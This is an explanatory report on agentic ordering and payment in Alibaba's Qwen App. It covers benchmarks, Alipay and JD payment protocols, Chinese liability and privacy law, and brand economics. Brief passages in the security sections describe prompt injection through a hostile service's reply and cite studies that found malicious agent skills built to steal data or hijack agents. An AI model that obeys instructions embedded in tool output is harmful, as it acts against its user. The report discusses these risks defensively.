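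A request for "my usual coffee" requires an assistant to work out the user's preferences from their history. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 invented users, whose more than 2,000 preferences must be inferred from past conversations, searches and orders. Some preferences change over time, and some records are misleading. Qwen3-Max, given the users' full history, attempted each task four times and succeeded in 28.4% of attempts on average. It completed 49.9% of the tasks at least once but only 10.5% all four times. One correct coffee order, like the one in the Tingchao TI test, is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will get the next one right.

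*VibeLifeBench* (2026) tests whether a model detects changes in circumstances. Its 200 everyday tasks each last several simulated weeks, and some changes happen without notification. The best model averaged 32.5 over three runs. This result matters more for the long-running brand agents Alibaba has described than for KFC's skill, because ordering lunch takes only minutes.

Alibaba has its own test of commercial work for merchants, which Alibaba's Kuo Zhang described in Fortune (2026). It has 107 tasks, such as listing a product or arranging freight, which count as complete only if the listing is live and correct or the goods can move. The best model completed 61.7%. Alibaba drew the tasks from its records of real small businesses, which makes them more realistic than invented ones. However, the test does not measure how often the Qwen App gets a consumer's order right, and Alibaba has not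 published that figure.

Most of these benchmarks tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so current models would probably score higher.

### Where errors enter

An order usually goes to the wrong store because the store name was incomplete or the location was wrong at the start. Even if every later step works, the meal can end up on the other side of the city. Showing the distance to the store helps only if the distance is right, which it was not in 懒人's test. A street address gives the customer a better chance of spotting the problem.

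The model may misread the request or forget part of it while choosing the food. Li and colleagues found that models had the most trouble with requirements about how items fit together, followed by quantities, and the least with requirements about the store. In the KFC example, the model should therefore be more likely to get "nearest" right than "for two". It could stay under 60 yuan by choosing one burger, one drink and two desserts, which most couples wouldn't consider a meal.

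An item can sell out after the assistant reads the menu but before the customer pays. 陈 found that Taobao's cheapest drink offers on 7 August, some at 1.90 yuan, sold out almost as soon as they opened. KFC's system could prevent an order for a sold-out item by checking the stock again at checkout. If it has sold out, the assistant would need to offer a replacement and ask the customer to approve it, because a silent substitution could break one of the original requirements.

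The price the app shows can become outdated if an offer ends or a coupon expires while the customer is still deciding. The assistant can also report a current price incorrectly. Even GPT-5.5, with thinking enabled, gave all the required prices and totals correctly in only 90.4% of Li and colleagues' tasks. That benchmark used a fixed catalogue without live stock, changing prices or distances, so its scores exclude most of the errors caused by sold-out items, expired offers or badly located shops. For the KFC meal, the simplest protection against an outdated price is for the app to get a new total from KFC just before payment and point out any difference from the price it first showed.

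## Payment and the limits a user can set

When someone orders a KFC meal on a phone themselves, they see the total and press a button, and the payment company takes that as consent. It checks whose account it is and whether there is enough money, but it doesn't need to check whether the customer wanted that meal. When an agent pays, the customer may never look at the total, so the payment system has to judge whether the charge fits an instruction the customer typed earlier, such as "a two-person meal under 60 yuan".

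Older kinds of automatic payment don't involve that judgment. 刘 (2026) explains in *为AI“花钱”定规则 京东发布国内首个智能体自主支付协议* that password-free payments and direct debits rely on a fixed, long-term permission, whereas an agent's charges arise from individual tasks. A customer who let KFC charge them without a password would have permitted both a 55-yuan dinner and a 75-yuan one.

### Alipay's three modes

Alipay, which handles payment in the Qwen App, belongs to Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group. It launched AI Pay (AI付), its service for purchases made through agents, in September 2025, about four months before Alibaba connected Alipay to the app.

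*Agent想花我的钱，要先过信任这一关* (唐辰, 2026) describes three ways for Alipay users to control what an agent spends. In the basic mode, the user confirms important payments by hand. Users can also write their own rules, such as automatic payment for physical goods under 200 yuan, or give the agent a fixed allowance to spend without asking.

Suppose KFC's two-person meal costs 55 yuan one day and 75 yuan another day because a coupon fails. Suppose also that Alipay counts a meal as physical goods and that the allowance is 300 yuan. The table uses these assumptions and leaves out any further check against the request.

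| Mode | The 55-yuan meal | The 75-yuan meal |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm each purchase | The user sees 55 yuan and approves it | The user sees 75 yuan and can refuse |
| Rule: pay automatically under 200 yuan | Alipay pays | Alipay pays, because 75 yuan is within the rule |
| Allowance of 300 yuan | Alipay pays, leaving 245 yuan | Alipay pays, leaving 225 yuan |

Rules and allowances limit how much a mistake can cost, but they do little to prevent one. The 200-yuan rule applies to each order separately, while the allowance limits total spending. If an agent kept reordering the 75-yuan meal by accident, the rule would never stop it, but the allowance would run out after four orders.

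To catch the 75-yuan charge automatically, the system has to check it against the limit in the user's request. An Alipay representative quoted by 唐辰 said that for every payment, the system first works out what the user really wanted and then matches it strictly against the authorization. If this check includes the 60-yuan limit, Alipay should stop the charge in all three modes.

Any program can tell that a 75-yuan meal exceeds a 60-yuan limit, but deciding whether one burger and two desserts are a meal for two takes the same kind of judgment that the assistant may already have got wrong. If the assistant passes on the limit as 80 yuan instead of 60, the payment check will approve the meal despite its price.

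In September, Alipay said it would launch an "AI wallet agent" for these checks. In an example from 智东西 (2026), *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*, Qwen finds and orders a coffee, while the wallet agent checks that the order is what the user wanted, that the process stayed within the user's permission and that the amount is right. Ant's trust system for agents, APASS, lets the payment through if everything fits, asks the user if there is doubt, and refuses if the agent has clearly exceeded its authority. Taken literally, these rules would have APASS refuse the 75-yuan meal. Asking would often be more useful, because the user might rather pay another 15 yuan than start again.

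The wallet agent is separate from Alipay's AI Wallet, released in May, where users manage their agents. Chen writes in *China’s Alipay Launches World's First Personal AI Wallet for Agentic Shopping* that users can authorize tasks there before and during payment and look up past transactions. 唐辰 writes that users can also set budgets and restrict the kinds of purchases an agent makes.

### Which modes work in the Qwen App

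Confirming each purchase is the only payment mode that the evidence connects to the Qwen App. The Shanghai course for older people teaches them to check a takeaway order in Qwen before confirming it. Paying through Qwen's newer AI glasses also takes a deliberate act. *AI支付进入“ChatGPT时刻”？* (李, 2026) describes the wearer looking at something and then nodding.

There is some evidence that users can give Qwen permission to pay in advance. 唐辰 writes that one sentence to Qwen is enough for it to order a coffee and pay, but the writer may have skipped the confirmation step. The account of the three modes does not identify the apps in which they work. A rule set in Alipay's AI Wallet might also apply to purchases made through Qwen, but Alipay has not been reported to offer that.

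The closest thing to a working example is in Taobao. A shopper there can ask for leggings at a target price, verify their identity and let the software buy them when the price falls, according to The Paypers' *Alipay AI Pay launches delegated purchasing on Taobao*. The permission ends after one purchase. This would suit the KFC order well, since the customer could authorize a single payment to KFC of less than 60 yuan. The feature uses a Qwen model, but shoppers reach it through the Taobao app.

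Alipay has been cautious with agents from other companies too. Lets Data Science's *Alipay Enables AI Agents to Complete User-Approved Payments* reports that people who pay through agents such as Claude Code must verify their identity and authorize every transaction.

An industry code published on 24 August 2026 makes automatic payment harder to introduce. The Payment & Clearing Association of China, whose members include banks and payment companies, drew it up under the central bank's guidance. Members must notify the association before they let agents start payments on their own, even within conditions the user has set, according to 杜 (2026), in *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地*. Rules and allowances in the Qwen App appear to fall under this requirement. Xinhua (2026), in *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》*, adds that members must use measures such as transaction limits and give customers a convenient way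 to switch agent payment off.

On a panel in September, the moderator asked four executives the most they would let an agent spend for them in a single payment next year. Han Xinyi, who runs Ant and chairs Alipay, said 200 yuan. 李 reports that Han was the only one of the four who had used AI payment, to buy a little over 40 yuan's worth of nuts and seaweed.

### Alipay's count of agent payments

Alipay reported 120 million agent payments in one week in February 2026, during the Qwen App's Lunar New Year campaign. On 26 May it put the total since launch at 300 million. That leaves at most 180 million payments in the about fourteen and a half weeks after the February announcement, or roughly 12 million a week, a tenth of the rate in the campaign week.

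陈 (2026), in *智能体商业6-12个月将迎爆发？*, cites Ant executive Li Jiajia as saying that most of the 300 million came from need rather than marketing. This is hard to reconcile with at least 40% of the total coming in one week of heavy subsidies. However, 陈 gives the 120 million without saying that it covers a single week. If it was a running total, the later average is still about 12 million, but the fall from the campaign week could be much smaller.

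Alipay had not updated the total by mid-August. In September it said that purchasing tasks given to agents had grown sevenfold in five months, but it did not give the starting number. All these figures cover AI Pay as a whole, including Luckin's mini program and other companies' glasses, so they do not show how many people paid in the Qwen App.

### The Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol

Alipay can compare a charge with a request only if the assistant passes on the request in a form Alipay's software can read. The Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol, or ACT, is meant to give assistants, shops and payment systems a common format. Alipay introduced it in January 2026 with the Qwen App, Taobao's instant-delivery service, the glasses maker Rokid, the ticket seller Damai and Alibaba Cloud's Bailian development platform. The Qwen App adopted it first, on 15 January, according to The Paypers' *Alipay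 rolls out the Agentic Commerce Trust Protocol in China*.

Version 2.0 followed in April. IIFAA, an industry alliance for online identity checks, developed it with a wider group of more than 20 companies, including Alipay and the AI company Zhipu. *一次接入、多端分发！支付宝 AI 开放平台开启邀测*, a company text carried by 财经网 (2026), describes the new version as a payment framework and a trust mechanism for agents, but does not list what data the protocol records.

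Sacra's *Alipay as Settlement Layer for Agents* divides the protocol's work into delegated authorization, payment and trust verification. In the KFC example, the agent would have to prove that the customer had allowed it to spend, Alipay would have to complete the payment, and KFC would need to know that the order did not come from a fraudulent bot. A record supporting all three steps would have to link the customer, the agent, the permission and the order. It is unclear whether the record would also keep the words "under 60 yuan", which the customer would need to dispute the 75-yuan meal.

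ACT covers the purchase, and Ant has a separate protocol, ASL, for secure connections between agents. BestHub's *How Ant Group’s ASL Protocol Bridges the Trust Gap in Multi‑Agent Collaboration* gives the example of a driver who tells AI glasses to pay for parking. The agent confirms the driver's identity, passes on the request, handles the authorization and produces a receipt.

APASS, the system that decides whether to pay, ask or refuse, also registers agents' identities and stores evidence of what they did. 李 reports that by 11 September it had connected more than a million agents, of which 110,000 were activated.

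### How JD.com and UnionPay handle the same problem

More detail is available about JD.com's Agent Autonomous Payment Protocol, published on 11 June. It turns the customer's request into a "mandate", a record that software can check. In 刘's example, a customer asks for flowers costing no more than 200 yuan. Before paying, the system checks the amount, type of goods and payee against the mandate. If the agent tries to buy a 300-yuan bouquet, the system refuses or asks the customer. It would treat the 75-yuan meal the same way.

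JD.com also grades how independently an agent can pay, from L0, where a person confirms every payment, to L5, where the agent pays entirely by itself. The protocol concentrates on L3 and L4. At L3, the agent can request payment within a single task, and the system decides whether the request is within the customer's limits. At L4, the agent can pay by itself as long as details such as the amount and the setting match what the customer has allowed. In Alipay, the confirmation mode corresponds to L0, and the rules and allowances are closest to L4.

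JD.com's system has two further protections against hijacked agents. At the moment of payment, it checks the user, the agent's version and the device or software environment the agent runs in. The money comes from a restricted account with limits on the amount, purpose, period and recipients, so a hijacked agent cannot reach the customer's main account. Customers can see what each agent has spent and withdraw its permission at any time.

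UnionPay, China's bank card network, released its Agentic Payment Open Protocol framework in April and tested it with a taxi booking in Hong Kong (UnionPay, 2026). According to *智能体支付开放生态哪家靠谱？*, a promotional article (日照新闻网, 2026), the customer first confirms what they want, and the agent then registers this "intent". The record includes the original request, the order, any conditions and a signature. UnionPay gives each agent an identity that other companies can look up, and it checks the registered intent before issuing a payment credential tied to it.

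The customer's confirmation is useful because it comes before the record is fixed. If the assistant had misread "under 60" as "under 80", the customer could notice the mistake. Confirming adds a step, which makes having an agent pay somewhat less convenient. Neither scheme would protect a KFC order in the Qwen App that the customer paid for through Alipay.

### Payments the user did not authorize

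If a thief takes over a customer's account and orders 20 KFC meals, Alipay would probably have to bear the loss. Article 57 of China's E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, makes the payment provider responsible for losses from an unauthorized payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault, for example because they gave someone else their password. The user must report the payment promptly after discovering it.

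The August code follows the same approach, on the principle that whoever provides the payment service is responsible for it. 杜 reports that this responsibility covers the safety of the user's account, money and information. The code also requires members to sign agreements with users that clearly state each side's responsibilities. It is an industry code rather than a law, so a customer's claim would rest mainly on the E-Commerce Law and any such agreement.

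Alipay has extended its promise to compensate customers, "you dare to pay, I dare to compensate" (你敢付，我敢赔), to payments by agents. 唐辰 presents this as protection if something goes wrong but gives no conditions or maximum amount. In September, Ant announced a loss guarantee called AgentSafePay, alongside an agreement between its international arm, Visa and Mastercard. 李 does not say whether the guarantee applies to Alipay users in China.

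Alipay's promise probably covers theft more readily than a poor purchase. Claw Times describes a money-back guarantee in Ant International's separate payment protocol as protection against account takeovers. Similarly, 众安在线's *网络支付账户资金损失保险条款（互联网 2026 版）* (2026), an ordinary insurance policy covering Alipay and WeChat accounts, pays when criminals steal a password or security device and take the money, but excludes transfers that the customer made voluntarily. Nothing links this policy to Alipay's promise.

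### Authorized payments for the wrong item

A customer who pays for the wrong meal has a weaker claim, which depends on who made the mistake. If KFC accepts an order for chicken burgers and hands over fish, Alibaba's and Alipay's systems have worked as intended, and KFC owes the customer a remedy for failing to supply what it sold.

A customer who approves a charge of 75 yuan shown in the app will probably have to pay it. Article 55 of the E-Commerce Law requires users to check the amount and the recipient before they issue a payment instruction. If the app shows 55 yuan but Alipay takes 75, the same article requires the payment provider to find and correct the error. The provider must also compensate the customer for any loss unless it can prove that it did not cause the error.

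The assistant may also order the wrong thing, such as one burger for two people. With KFC's skill, the customer could reasonably blame Alibaba, whose assistant chose the meal. With a brand agent, the customer would have a stronger case against the brand.

Alibaba's terms try to limit its liability. The app's registration notice, *千问算法及模型备案信息说明*, lists the app under its earlier name, Tongyi (通义), and names the same operating company as the Tongyi user agreement, *通义用户服务协议* (2025). Under the agreement, the company does not guarantee third-party services and accepts no liability for losses they cause. Users are responsible for everything done through their accounts unless the company is at fault. The agreement dates from March 2025, before people could pay in the chat, and Alibaba may since have replaced it.

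A disclaimer about third parties may not cover a mistake by Alibaba's own assistant. China's Consumer Rights Protection Law also voids standard terms that unfairly remove a business's responsibility to consumers. But the agreement warns users that the model's answers can be wrong and tells them to check important information. Alibaba could argue that a customer who approved the order had the chance to check it.

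Chinese consumers can generally return online purchases within seven days without giving a reason, but the law excludes fresh and perishable goods. If an agent ordered an unwanted meal from KFC, the user would therefore have to rely on KFC's goodwill or prove that someone had made an error.

The hardest case is the 75-yuan meal bought from an allowance. The customer authorized the agent to spend up to 300 yuan, so Alipay could say the payment was authorized. The customer could reply that they had authorized only a meal under 60 yuan, which would make the provider responsible under Article 57. The E-Commerce Law does not mention AI agents or say which of the two permissions counts. *支付宝董事长韩歆毅：当Agent替人买单，如何做到“可信支付”？* (丁, 2026) reported that in August Han named three unresolved questions about AI payment: the limits of responsibility, how to trust an agent's identity, and how much independence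 to give it.

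## Memory, personal data and the safety of third-party agents

The 60-yuan KFC order needs only a location, a budget and perhaps a membership number, and the app could delete all three once the order is complete. The agents that Alibaba described in June would remember customers for months and contact them unprompted, so Alibaba and its partners would have to keep much more information about each person.

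### What memory and proactive service require

To send a useful unprompted message, an agent needs a stored fact about the user, an event that triggers the message, and permission to send it. In the simplest of Alibaba's examples, a brand stores a customer's loyalty points and their expiry date, a program checks the date each day, and the customer gets a reminder. This doesn't require a language model, and shops have sent similar reminders by text message for years.

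The Luckin queue warning that Ke describes is harder. The agent would have to know which customers usually buy coffee around noon, and from which branch. It would also need a forecast of the queue there, presumably from Luckin. If Luckin told every regular noon customer to order an hour early, the queue might move to eleven o'clock.

China Eastern's personal itineraries would depend most on memory. Someone who flew to Chengdu every month for work might get a suggested flight before the next trip. The suggestion would be a nuisance if that person had changed jobs, so passengers would need a way to see and correct what the agent had stored.

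The phone's settings determine whether the Qwen App can send notifications at all. A user might want to allow China Eastern's messages and block KFC's, but Alibaba's June statement does not describe an in-app setting for individual brands.

Ke described memory and proactive service in the present tense but used the future tense for the Luckin and China Eastern agents. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, repeated the general claim, which could have led readers to think the features already worked. Wu more clearly placed them on Qwen's roadmap.

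| Example | Stored information | Trigger | Status by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring points | Membership, balance, expiry date | The date approaches | Announced in June; no reported release |
| Luckin queue warning | Usual branch and time | A forecast of long queues | Announced in June; no reported release |
| China Eastern itineraries | Travel plans and preferences | Probably an upcoming trip | Agent in testing in June; no reported release |
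| SF Express address book | Addresses the customer sends to | None; the customer asks | Described as available on 10 August |
| Scheduled tasks | The user's instructions | A time the user sets | Available since early August |

The features in the last two rows are the closest to this that have launched. According to 徐, the SF Express agent can remember addresses, so a customer can ask it to send a document to "my client in Shanghai" without typing the address again, but the customer still starts the conversation. Scheduled tasks, which TechNode reported in August, let the main assistant compile industry news or sort email at regular times. The user has already asked for the result, so the assistant doesn't have to judge whether a message would be welcome.

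In April, when China Eastern joined, Alibaba described the app as "evolving into a proactive intelligent companion". In August, Xu still described more proactive service from partners as something for the future.

### Who sees what when a user links an account

Alibaba did not specify in its launch statements which company sees which information once a customer links a KFC membership to a Qwen account. The table is an inference from what each company has to do.

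| Company | Needs for the order | Could also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, through Qwen | The request, the location, the menu and the final price | How often the customer orders, and what they considered but did not buy |
| KFC | The branch, the food, the membership number and confirmation of payment | With a brand agent, whatever the customer types to it |
| Alipay | The payer, the recipient and the amount | The original request, if Alipay checks the charge against it |

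KFC and Alipay would see most of this even if the customer ordered in KFC's own app and paid with Alipay. The main change is the addition of Qwen, which could see the same person's flights, parcels and search for a flat as well as the meals KFC knows about. Alipay's new checks also reduce privacy, because Alipay may receive part of the customer's request as well as the amount.

The Tongyi user agreement of March 2025 names Shanghai Zhixin Puhui Technology as the assistant's provider. It counts text, images, audio and video that users submit as "input", which would include a photo of a passport. That matters because Alibaba introduced help with passport renewals, household registration and social benefits in January. The app explains the procedure and links to official channels, so users may be able to enter their details there instead of in the chat.

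In its rules on children's data, *千问产品儿童个人信息保护规则*, Alibaba promises to store the data in China by default and to keep it only as long as necessary. The rules also require contractors to follow Alibaba's instructions, report leaks promptly, delete the data when the relationship ends, and not pass the work to anyone else. These requirements suit a company that processes data on Alibaba's behalf better than they suit KFC, which needs order records for its own accounts and membership scheme.

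### Yingmi's agent and a customer's investments

Yingmi's agent, Qieman Xiaogu, offers two services that need very different amounts of data. It can suggest funds for spare money without requiring an account, although a good adviser would also ask about income, debts and how much loss the customer could bear.

The second service examines the customer's holdings, with permission. If two of a customer's funds hold mostly the same technology shares, the agent could point out the overlap and suggest a change. To do this, Yingmi's system needs a record of which funds the customer owns and the amount in each.

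Qwen may not need access to the investment account, but the answer appears inside Alibaba's app. A reply such as "70% of your money is in technology shares" reveals a lot about the account even if Yingmi never sends Alibaba the full list of holdings. If Qwen stores such replies, the main assistant might be able to use them later.

### What the Personal Information Protection Law requires

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats financial accounts as sensitive information, along with medical records, a person's movements and all data about children under 14. When a company relies on consent to handle sensitive data, Article 29 requires separate consent, so a general "I agree" at registration would not cover Yingmi's review of someone's investments. Yingmi would also have to explain why it needed the data and how using it could affect the customer.

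Consent must be informed, voluntary and explicit. A company must ask again if it changes the purpose, the method or the kind of data. A customer who lets Yingmi check their holdings for overlapping funds has not agreed to let it use those holdings to choose which new funds to advertise.

Article 13 lets a company use information without consent if it needs that information to carry out a contract with the customer, so KFC can use an order to prepare the meal. Luckin would have difficulty using that exception to keep a record of someone's coffee habits for future queue warnings, because it doesn't need the record to sell them coffee.

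The rules on **sharing** data are stricter when the recipient will use the data for its own purposes. If Alibaba relies on consent to pass such data to a brand, Article 23 requires it to tell the user the brand's name and contact details, what data the brand will receive, and why and how the brand will use them. The user must then consent separately. If the "one-click authorization" in the August launch reports is meant for users, it could meet these requirements, but only if the screen before the click gives that information.

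*我国生成式人工智能App隐私政策研究* (2025), a study of nine Chinese generative AI apps, found that their privacy policies were often hard to read and not very transparent. Some were also too long and poorly organized.

Article 15 requires companies to make it convenient to withdraw consent. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, but Article 47 generally requires the company to delete data it held on the basis of that consent. The company also cannot refuse service to someone who withdraws consent, unless it needs the data to provide that service. If a customer withdrew consent, Yingmi could therefore stop reviewing their holdings but should still answer general questions about funds.

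Withdrawing permission becomes complicated when two companies hold copies of the data. Revoking Yingmi's access would stop it from reading new data under that permission, but the chat with the remark about technology shares could remain in Qwen. The customer might have to ask Alibaba separately to delete it.

Proactive messages can also be marketing. A reminder that points will expire is mostly a service to the customer, whereas a suggestion to buy the same coffee again is closer to an advertisement. Article 24 requires a company that uses automated decisions for marketing to offer an option that does not depend on personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse. China's Advertising Law generally prohibits sending electronic advertisements to people who have not agreed to or requested them.

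### Risks from outside agents and skills

An assistant that uses only Alibaba's services depends on one group's software. Each outside partner adds software and data that Alibaba does not control, which can cause problems even if the partner is honest.

The main assistant reads content from outside services before it recommends anything, and it may repeat a misleading claim as its own judgment. For example, a restaurant might describe a one-person meal as "perfect for two". A language model can also mistake text in a service's reply for an instruction, so a hostile service might influence what the assistant does next.

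An agent may have more access than it needs. A weather agent needs the user's approximate location but not their past orders. If someone breaks into the weather company's systems, each unnecessary permission adds to the data they can take.

Updates can also break a service that worked when the company tested it. A restaurant might start sending prices in fen (hundredths of a yuan) while the assistant still expects yuan. A 55-yuan meal would then appear to cost 5,500 yuan. A spending limit would stop that purchase, but not one with the opposite error, where the meal would appear to cost 0.55 yuan.

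### How common security flaws are

Researchers have measured flaws in public marketplaces for agent skills, but not in Alibaba's. In the marketplaces they studied, a skill is usually a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a user adds to a general AI agent. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined skills from two such marketplaces in December 2025, about two months after Anthropic added skills to its programming agent, Claude Code. After removing duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, the researchers had 31,132 skills, with 3,574 scripts among them.

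Of these, 26.1%, or about 8,100, had at least one vulnerability. *SkillProbe* (2026), which summarizes the result, adds that skills with scripts were 2.12 times as likely to be vulnerable as those without. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so the figure may include skills whose authors meant no harm. A later study by some of the same researchers tested the behavior of 98,380 skills and found deliberate attacks, some meant to steal data and others to take control of the agent.

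Marketplaces now scan skills automatically, but their results differ widely. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that scanners marked 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. The researchers say a high rate of false alarms could explain the large shares, though ClawHub may instead attract worse skills.

False alarms can easily outnumber real threats when few skills are malicious. Suppose 10 skills out of 1,000 are malicious, and a scanner catches nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. About 50 of the 59 or so skills it flags would be harmless. A marketplace that removed every flagged skill would remove the work of many honest developers and still miss one malicious skill.

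*SkillProbe* proposes checking skills before a marketplace lists them. One check compares a skill's description with what it does, so a restaurant finder that read the user's email would fail. Another looks for skills that become dangerous when combined, such as one that reads private addresses and one that sends data elsewhere. A platform would also have to repeat the checks after updates, which can introduce new problems.

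These percentages are a poor guide to the Qwen App. A few large companies supplied its first skills, whereas the marketplaces in these studies take submissions from a much wider public. KFC's skill also appears to connect to KFC's own ordering system, so users don't install a package from an unknown developer. The skills for Alibaba's AI glasses are more like those in the studies, because any developer can make one.

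### Chinese rules that apply to consumer agents

Several Chinese rules apply to different parts of an agent's work. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, are probably the most important for the relationship between Alibaba and its partners. They require a platform to state outside providers' data security duties in its rules or contracts and to make sure the providers meet them. If a provider breaks those rules and harms a user, the platform can share responsibility. The regulations also require platforms that push personalized information to let users turn it off and delete the labels attached to them. This would probably cover proactive suggestions in the Qwen App.

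The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms prohibit unreasonable price differences based on a person's preferences or buying habits, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by 解, 任 and 周 (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. Luckin could remember that someone buys a latte every morning, but could not use that to charge them more than other customers without a good reason.

Since September 2025, AI services have also had to label the content they generate. According to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王, 洪 and colleagues, 2026), also from Han Kun, ten government departments issued procedures in April 2026 for reviewing the ethics of AI projects. The internet regulator has also published draft rules on digital humans, which could affect a brand that gave its agent a human face.

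The Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, have had the most visible effect on the Qwen App. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction. *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能* (林, 2026), in the Southern Metropolis Daily, quotes the exemption for customer service, work assistants, education and similar services that do not involve such interaction.

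A service covered by the Measures must have a mode for minors and cannot offer minors virtual partners or relatives. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other human-like services. A provider must send the authorities a safety assessment when it launches such a service, changes it substantially, or reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

### Why Qwen and Doubao closed user-made agents

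Neither Alibaba nor ByteDance gave the new Measures as its reason for removing the chatbots. Alibaba cited "function upgrade and maintenance" in a Qwen notice quoted in IT之家's *阿里千问：拟人化互动类智能体、用户自建智能体7月10日下线* (2026). ByteDance cited a "product function adjustment" for its assistant, Doubao. Neither company answered Caixin's questions about the decision, according to *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026).

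Lv (2026) wrote in the English article *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* that both companies had cited uncertainty about the rules. Lv's earlier Chinese article for 第一财经 attributed that connection to people in the industry, and the only company explanation it quoted was Doubao's "product function adjustment". The English version also misdates the notices to 3 June instead of 3 July, so the claim about the companies' explanation is probably an editing error too.

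The Measures are still the most likely reason. Both companies chose the day the Measures took effect, and Qwen's notice used almost the same Chinese term for "human-like interactive agents" as the Measures do. Tencent had closed a similar feature in its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. In late June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules, as 每日经济新闻 reported in *突发！豆包、千问：将下线智能体功能* (2026).

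The Measures did not require companies to close every user-made agent. ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, a separate app where they could still create characters. People in the industry told 第一财经 that the operator of a general assistant with a huge number of user-made characters could not review them all to the required standard. Closure was the safer choice because the authorities had not yet published detailed standards. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) describes Qwen's agents as offline until Alibaba works out how to comply.

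Cost may have contributed. 凤凰网科技's *千问功能重大调整，不再支持用户创建智能体* (2026) relays a suggestion that casual chats with invented characters used a lot of computing power and earned little. That could explain why Alibaba didn't try harder to save the feature, but it doesn't explain the date.

Qwen's notices gave two closing dates for its agents. The notice that IT之家 quotes set 10 July for human-like and user-made agents, while a pop-up reminder gave 15 July for the whole agent service. Alibaba may have planned two stages or postponed the closure. Qwen users also had less time than Doubao users to save their chats. According to the Chinese notices, Doubao users could view old chats until 15 October, while Qwen users would lose access when the service closed. TechNode, however, reported that the October date applied to both platforms.

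The discontinued agents had little in common with the brand agents that opened in August. Caixin's *千问、豆包将下线“智能体”功能* (关 and 顾, 2026) describes them as themed chatbots built on a body of reference material. 付 and 冯 (2026) tested Qwen and Doubao for *多平台宣布下线AI对话智能体功能！* and found that Doubao users could give an agent a role, a name and a copy of their own voice. Qwen had many official agents, as well as agents that users had made public.

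| | User-made agents, closed in July | Brand agents, opened in August |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs them | Users create them; Alibaba hosts them | A named company |
| Typical purpose | Conversation with a character, or a simple tool | Parcels, rentals, investments and other services |
| Connection to orders or accounts | Generally none | Often essential |
| Position under the Measures | Covered if they provide sustained emotional interaction | Generally exempt as customer service |

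The closure also removed useful tools unrelated to companionship. Alibaba did not tell 林 whether they would return. The companies that run brand agents are easier for Alibaba to identify and supervise than a large number of anonymous creators.

A brand's agent could lose its customer-service exemption if it offers sustained emotional interaction, because the Measures apply to such interaction whoever provides it. An SF Express agent that arranges shipments is plainly customer service. It would be harder for Luckin to defend an agent as customer service if it remembered a customer's breakup, sent a comforting message every morning and then recommended a drink.

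## What brands gain and lose, and the rival assistants

Digital orders already made up about 95% of sales in the third quarter of 2025 at restaurants owned by Yum China, which operates KFC in China. The benefit the Qwen App can offer KFC is orders it would otherwise have missed. In return, KFC lets another company's assistant act as an intermediary with some of its customers.

### The brands' existing channels

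The 95% combines KFC's own app with outside delivery platforms, so it doesn't show how many customers KFC reaches by itself. Membership is a better guide. Members accounted for about 57% of sales at KFC and Pizza Hut in the same quarter, and the company could identify the buyer in each of those orders. By early 2026, Yum China had more than 270 million members who had bought something in the past year.

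Delivery made up 54% of company sales in that quarter, up from 42% a year earlier, and outside platforms can sharply affect these sales. In 2025 the platforms spent heavily on discounts. In the third quarter of 2026, chief executive Joey Wat said those subsidies had made the year-on-year comparison harder and put pressure on same-store sales, according to 金融界's *百胜中国(09987)发布第三季度业绩，净利润3.11亿美元 同比增加10%* (2026). Wat also blamed bad weather in August.

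中财网's *百胜中国Q3业绩稳增 加盟扩张提速 股东回报强化* (2026) reported that KFC's same-store sales fell 3% in that quarter while transactions rose 3%. The average order was therefore about 6% smaller. If an AI assistant became a large source of orders, its discounts could affect KFC's sales in the same way.

Luckin has more to protect because it built its chain around ordering through its own app and mini programs, where it decides which coupons each customer sees. It also doesn't rely on Qwen alone, because it has offered ordering tools for other AI software since June.

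Mixue is different because it gets almost all its revenue from selling ingredients, packaging and equipment to franchisees. Any extra drink a franchisee sells helps Mixue, whichever app the order comes through. But the drinks are so cheap that a fee of one yuan per order would take a quarter of the price of a four-yuan lemonade, and the franchisee would probably have to pay it.

### What Qwen adds and what it takes away

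KFC can offer a chat assistant without Alibaba. In January 2026 Yum China gave all users of KFC's app an ordering agent called Smart K. According to AllMind's transcript, *YUMC Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2 million members had used it, especially for breakfast and coffee. That is less than 1% of active members, although the count came soon after launch.

Smart K can only help people who have opened KFC's app, while Qwen might reach someone who is planning a train journey and realizes they will need lunch. KFC gains a sale if that person would otherwise have bought noodles at the station. If they would have opened KFC's app five minutes later, the sale has only moved to a channel KFC controls less. KFC can't tell these cases apart by counting Qwen orders. It would have to check whether the same members started ordering less in its own app.

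KFC's app lets the company put a new burger at the top of the screen or suggest a dessert at checkout. When a customer orders through a skill, Alibaba's assistant determines whether the customer hears about either. A brand agent lets KFC control the wording again, but only after the customer has chosen to talk to KFC.

How much this matters depends on the product. Chen Yuming, a developer interviewed in 界面新闻's *微信迎来史上最大更新* (2026), expects mini programs to split into two groups: services such as shopping and education that still need their own screens to build trust, and services such as weather and documents that an assistant can call without the user seeing them. A regular coffee order is close to the second group. Skipping Luckin's home page makes little difference to a customer who wants the same latte every morning, but it deprives Luckin of a daily chance to sell them something else.

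### Choosing a shop when the customer names none

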